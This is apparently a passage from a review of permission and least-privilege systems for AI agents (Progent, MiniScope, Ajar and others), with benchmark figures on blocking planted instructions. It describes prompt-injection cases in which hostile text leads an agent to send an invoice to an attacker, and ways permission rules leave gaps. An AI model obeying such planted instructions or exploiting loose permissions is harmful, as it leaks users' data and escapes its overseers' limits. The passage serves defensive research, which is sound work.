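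The credential, such as an access token for the mail service, also limits what the agent can do. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, notes that companies typically give an agent fixed credentials for everything its role might require. For this task, the token could instead permit reading and sending but not deleting. The mail service would then refuse a deletion even if the harness failed to block it. Credentials can also be temporary. *SafeHarness* (2026) issues each tool a token that expires after a set time or number of uses.

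Finally, the harness asks a person to approve the email. *Agentao* (2026) gives each call one of three outcomes: allow, ask or refuse. It applies fixed safety refusals before ordinary rules, so a broad permission can't override them.

| Call | Tool | Arguments | Credential | Person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_email` for the invoice | pass | pass | pass | not asked | runs |
| `read_email` on Maria's message | pass | pass | pass | not asked | runs |
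| `send_email` to the accounts team | pass | pass | pass | approves | runs |
| `send_email` to the outside address | pass | fail | would pass | not asked | refused |
| `delete_email` | fail | not checked | would fail | not asked | refused |

Without the argument rule, the invoice would go to the attacker unless the person noticed. The mail service would accept the call because the token permits sending to anyone. Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem in a system that correctly records the one permitted recipient but then issues a credential for sending mail in general. Every component works as designed, but nothing enforces the limit on recipients. Either the harness has to check the recipient before sending the call, or the mail service has to support that restriction.

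### Progent's rules for tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that checks both tools and arguments. Each rule allows or forbids a tool and can set conditions on its arguments, such as a particular recipient. When the agent makes a call, Progent tests the rules that forbid it, then the rules that allow it, and blocks the call if none applies. This check does not use a language model.

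A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text, and may propose changes as the agent learns more. In one example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The list calls for posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules for reading email and posting to Slack.

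Progent then compares A(P), the set of calls that the current rules allow, with A(P′), the set that the proposed rules would allow. If

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

the new rules permit nothing extra, and they take effect automatically. Otherwise they need approval. Adding the Slack tool therefore needs approval, but restricting it to the user's own account does not. A logic solver makes the comparison, so an attacker who misleads the language model still can't add `send_email` unnoticed. In the tests, 6% of updates needed approval.

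Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, Slack, travel and office tasks in which some of the text the agent reads contains planted instructions. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule writer, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agents completed about as many tasks as they did without Progent.

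The harness in these tests approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules and each expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. The AgentDojo setup was not fully automatic, though, because the researchers had written general rules allowing harmless read-only tools. Progent also has fewer attacks to prevent with newer models. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

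### MiniScope's search for the smallest permission

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, work with the permissions that online services already offer. Services such as Gmail divide access into scopes, each of which covers a set of operations. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope chooses the scopes that minimise:

Σ cost(v) × x(v)

Here x(v) is 1 if MiniScope chooses scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of operations that scope permits. At least one chosen scope has to cover each call in the plan. Suppose a mail service has a reading scope with 30 operations, a sending scope with 2 and a full-access scope with 50. A plan that reads and sends mail could use the first two scopes, which permit 32 operations in total, or the full-access scope, which permits 50, so MiniScope picks the first two.

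The user can refuse a new scope or grant it once, for the current session, or indefinitely. MiniScope keeps the login credentials and gives the agent only a session token. It checks each call against the granted scopes before adding the credentials and passing the call to the service.

These steps added 1% to 6% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how readily they gave lasting permission. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how many attacks MiniScope stops. It would let the agent email the invoice to the attacker, because one sending scope covers every recipient. MiniScope therefore needs argument rules as well.

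There may also be no single smallest permission, as *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) argues. For example, one scope might allow reading all mail, while another allows reading and editing a single folder. Either is enough to read a message in that folder, but neither contains the other. One could choose the scope that allows fewer operations, but the user might not consider it safer.

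### How much the rules leave open

A test in which every attack fails doesn't show what else the rules would have allowed. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether five systems would allow calls that the agent had not made. They generated 3,551 possible calls for AgentDojo's 97 tasks and labelled each by whether the task needed it. They weighted unneeded calls by potential harm, so a needless money transfer counted 27 times as much as a needless read.

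The table shows results with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the rules or judging the calls. The last two rows are reference points that the researchers built from the known solutions.

| System | Unneeded calls allowed (weighted by harm) | Needed calls allowed | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
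| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | not measured | 92.4% | 89.0% |
| Correct tool names only | 35.5% | 100% | | |
| Correct tool names and arguments | 0.2% | 91% | | |

A perfect list of permitted tool names still allowed more than a third of the weighted unneeded calls. Adding the correct arguments to the list blocked nearly all of them, which is strong evidence that a permission system needs rules for arguments.

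Progent and AC4A allowed similar amounts of unneeded access, but agents' task completion rate was 37 percentage points higher with Progent. Part of Progent's advantage comes from narrowing its rules during the task. When the researchers kept its initial rules fixed, the unneeded access it allowed rose from 10.3% to 16.0%.

The confidence intervals for unneeded access overlap among the first four systems, so their ranking is uncertain. Auto mode clearly allowed more unneeded access than those four, but it is designed to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or outside the user's environment, rather than everything a task doesn't need.

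### Deciding in advance what a task needs

A rule writer has to predict which tools the agent will need, because a plan that omits a necessary tool blocks a legitimate task. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) measured how often this happens. GPT-5.2 read each request and the tool catalogue, then wrote a plan listing the permitted tools, limits on their arguments and any required order. An ordinary program checked recorded AgentDojo runs against the plans.

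In the results for 76 tasks, a task counts as interrupted if the program refused at least one legitimate call or flagged one for review. The last column gives the results when the program always allowed tools that only read the user's own data.

| What the program checks | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks interrupted | Interrupted, with local reads allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | | |
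| Tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 8.8% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 25.4% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.6% |

At least 15% of legitimate tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out. Always allowing local reads avoided many interruptions without letting more attacks succeed, because the attacks did their damage in a later step, such as sending an email. Exempting web page fetches is riskier, because a web address can carry private data out. When Shavit exempted that tool too, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 2.0% to 5.8% under the strictest check.

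Checking the order of calls disrupted the most tasks for the protection it added. With local reads allowed, it cut successful attacks by about 2 percentage points but raised the share of tasks with a call refused outright from 8.8% to 23.2%. A fixed order blocks an agent that reaches the same result through a different sequence of calls.

A second model can recover some of the blocked work. Shavit had a second model review the flagged calls without seeing any tool results, so text planted in those results couldn't reach it directly. With tool and argument checks and local reads allowed, the reviewer approved 7 of 28 legitimate calls and none of 226 harmful ones.

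These figures come from replaying old GPT-4o runs, which requires assuming that an agent gives up after a refusal. A real agent might find another way to finish the task or to do harm. When Shavit ran a live test with GPT-5.2, the agent followed the planted instructions in none of 20 runs, so there were no attacks for the checks to stop.

The permissions a task needs also depend on how the agent does it. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent can prepare a report from approved records on the company's own system or send a larger set of data to an outside service. Every permission in the second plan may be necessary for that plan, even though the task doesn't require it. Zhou and Zhang suggest that the agent first look for an adequate plan π that satisfies:

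A(π) ⊆ G

where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan needs and G is the set the user has already granted. Only if no such plan exists should the agent ask for more.

### Rules from people, models and past use

People can write precise rules for dangers they know about. With handwritten Progent rules, Shi and colleagues reduced the attack success rate on ASB to zero, compared with 3.9% for generated rules. Mellafe Zuvic's operator-written rules blocked none of ten legitimate calls, though that is a small test. But people can't write a separate set of rules for every request a user might make.

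Models can write permission rules for each request, but they often grant more access than the request needs. Zhu and colleagues gave models a plan and the service's list of scopes, then asked for the smallest set of scopes that would let the plan run. Commercial models chose the correct set 70% to 83% of the time, and open models 20% to 34%. This problem was easier than Shavit's because the plan already listed the calls.

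Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of the rules should come from a model, since an attacker who can mislead the agent might also mislead a model that writes the rules. Progent, ToolFence and Shavit's system reduce this risk by writing the first rules before any outside text arrives. That doesn't help if the request is vague. A model writing rules for the request "deal with my inbox" has little basis for deciding whether to allow deletion.

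Past decisions can supply some of that missing information. Permission Assistant is designed to use a record of them, but it had none in the test that produced the figures above. When Sharma and colleagues gave it a record, the unneeded access it allowed fell from 8.1% to 2.2%, but the share of needed calls it allowed also fell, from 96.1% to 87.7%. They built the record from the correct answers to other benchmark tasks. Real users approve most prompts, including some dangerous ones, so a system that learned from their decisions could become too permissive.

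Permissions can also outlast their purpose. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from keeping access minimal for as long as an agent is in use. For example, a permission granted to send one invoice might still be active a month later. MiniScope limits this by discarding session permissions when the session ends, but a user who chooses "Always allow" has to remember to revoke that permission.

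It makes sense for people to write fixed rules that apply to every task and for a model to write narrower rules within them. Progent supports this by checking the fixed rules first, so generated rules can't permit a call that a fixed rule forbids. For example, a company could permanently forbid payments to unlisted accounts and let the model decide which listed account a particular task needs.

### A restart setting that also allowed killing services

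Even a careful rule can grant more than its author intended, because services often bundle permissions. In *The best thing I did for my agents*, Saxton (2026) describes replacing an agent's command line with a few narrow tools for managing containers, which are packaged services running on a home server. The agent needed to restart containers, but the access-control software's restart setting also allowed it to stop and kill them.

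Saxton left the setting off and built a tool that stops the service and starts it again, so the agent could do this without permission to kill anything.

The list of protected services had another gap. It contained only names, but the container software also accepted ID numbers, so a request that used an ID would have passed the check. Saxton's tool now looks up the service's standard name before it checks the list. If the list is missing or damaged, the tool refuses every action.

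The agent might ask Saxton to approve installing one version of a service, and a newer version might become available before Saxton agrees. The update tool therefore takes the approved version as an argument and does not run the update if the available version has changed.

This is one person's account of a home system, but commercial products bundle permissions too. Zhu and colleagues found six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only tools for reading email, which needed permission for 32 operations, but it requested permission for 50, including changing and deleting emails. The companies may have changed these connectors since the 2025 study.

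A permission's name does not reliably indicate what it covers. Zhu and colleagues found Google Calendar scopes whose names were misleading about which ones were broader. A developer can check for this by using a test account to try operations the agent should not be able to perform.

### Finding a tool without gaining permission to use it

Tool search should make a tool visible without making it callable. Suppose the agent handling Maria's invoice searches for a way to save attachments and finds `export_mailbox`. It can now read the definition and write a valid call, but the harness should refuse the call because nobody has approved that tool for the task. Progent and ScopeGate both refuse any tool that their rules don't mention. A rule that approves every tool on a server lets the agent call any of them it finds, and may also cover tools the server adds later.

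The agent may really need the tool it found. Zhou and Zhang propose approving limited exploration first, so the agent can work out what it needs, and then requiring separate approval for any extra access. The Model Context Protocol likewise recommends starting with minimal permissions and requesting more as needed. If the agent requests `export_mailbox` to save one invoice, it should explain that the tool copies every message, so the user can see that this goes far beyond the task.

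Approval must come from the user, another authorised person or a rule set in advance. An agent may learn from a document or tool result which tool would help, but that content can't authorise the agent to use the tool. If a retrieved file includes a claim that the administrator has approved a full export, the harness should check its own records for that approval.

The search could also leave out tools that the user has no authority to approve, which would prevent some failed calls. The harness would still need to check each call, because the user might withdraw permission after the search.
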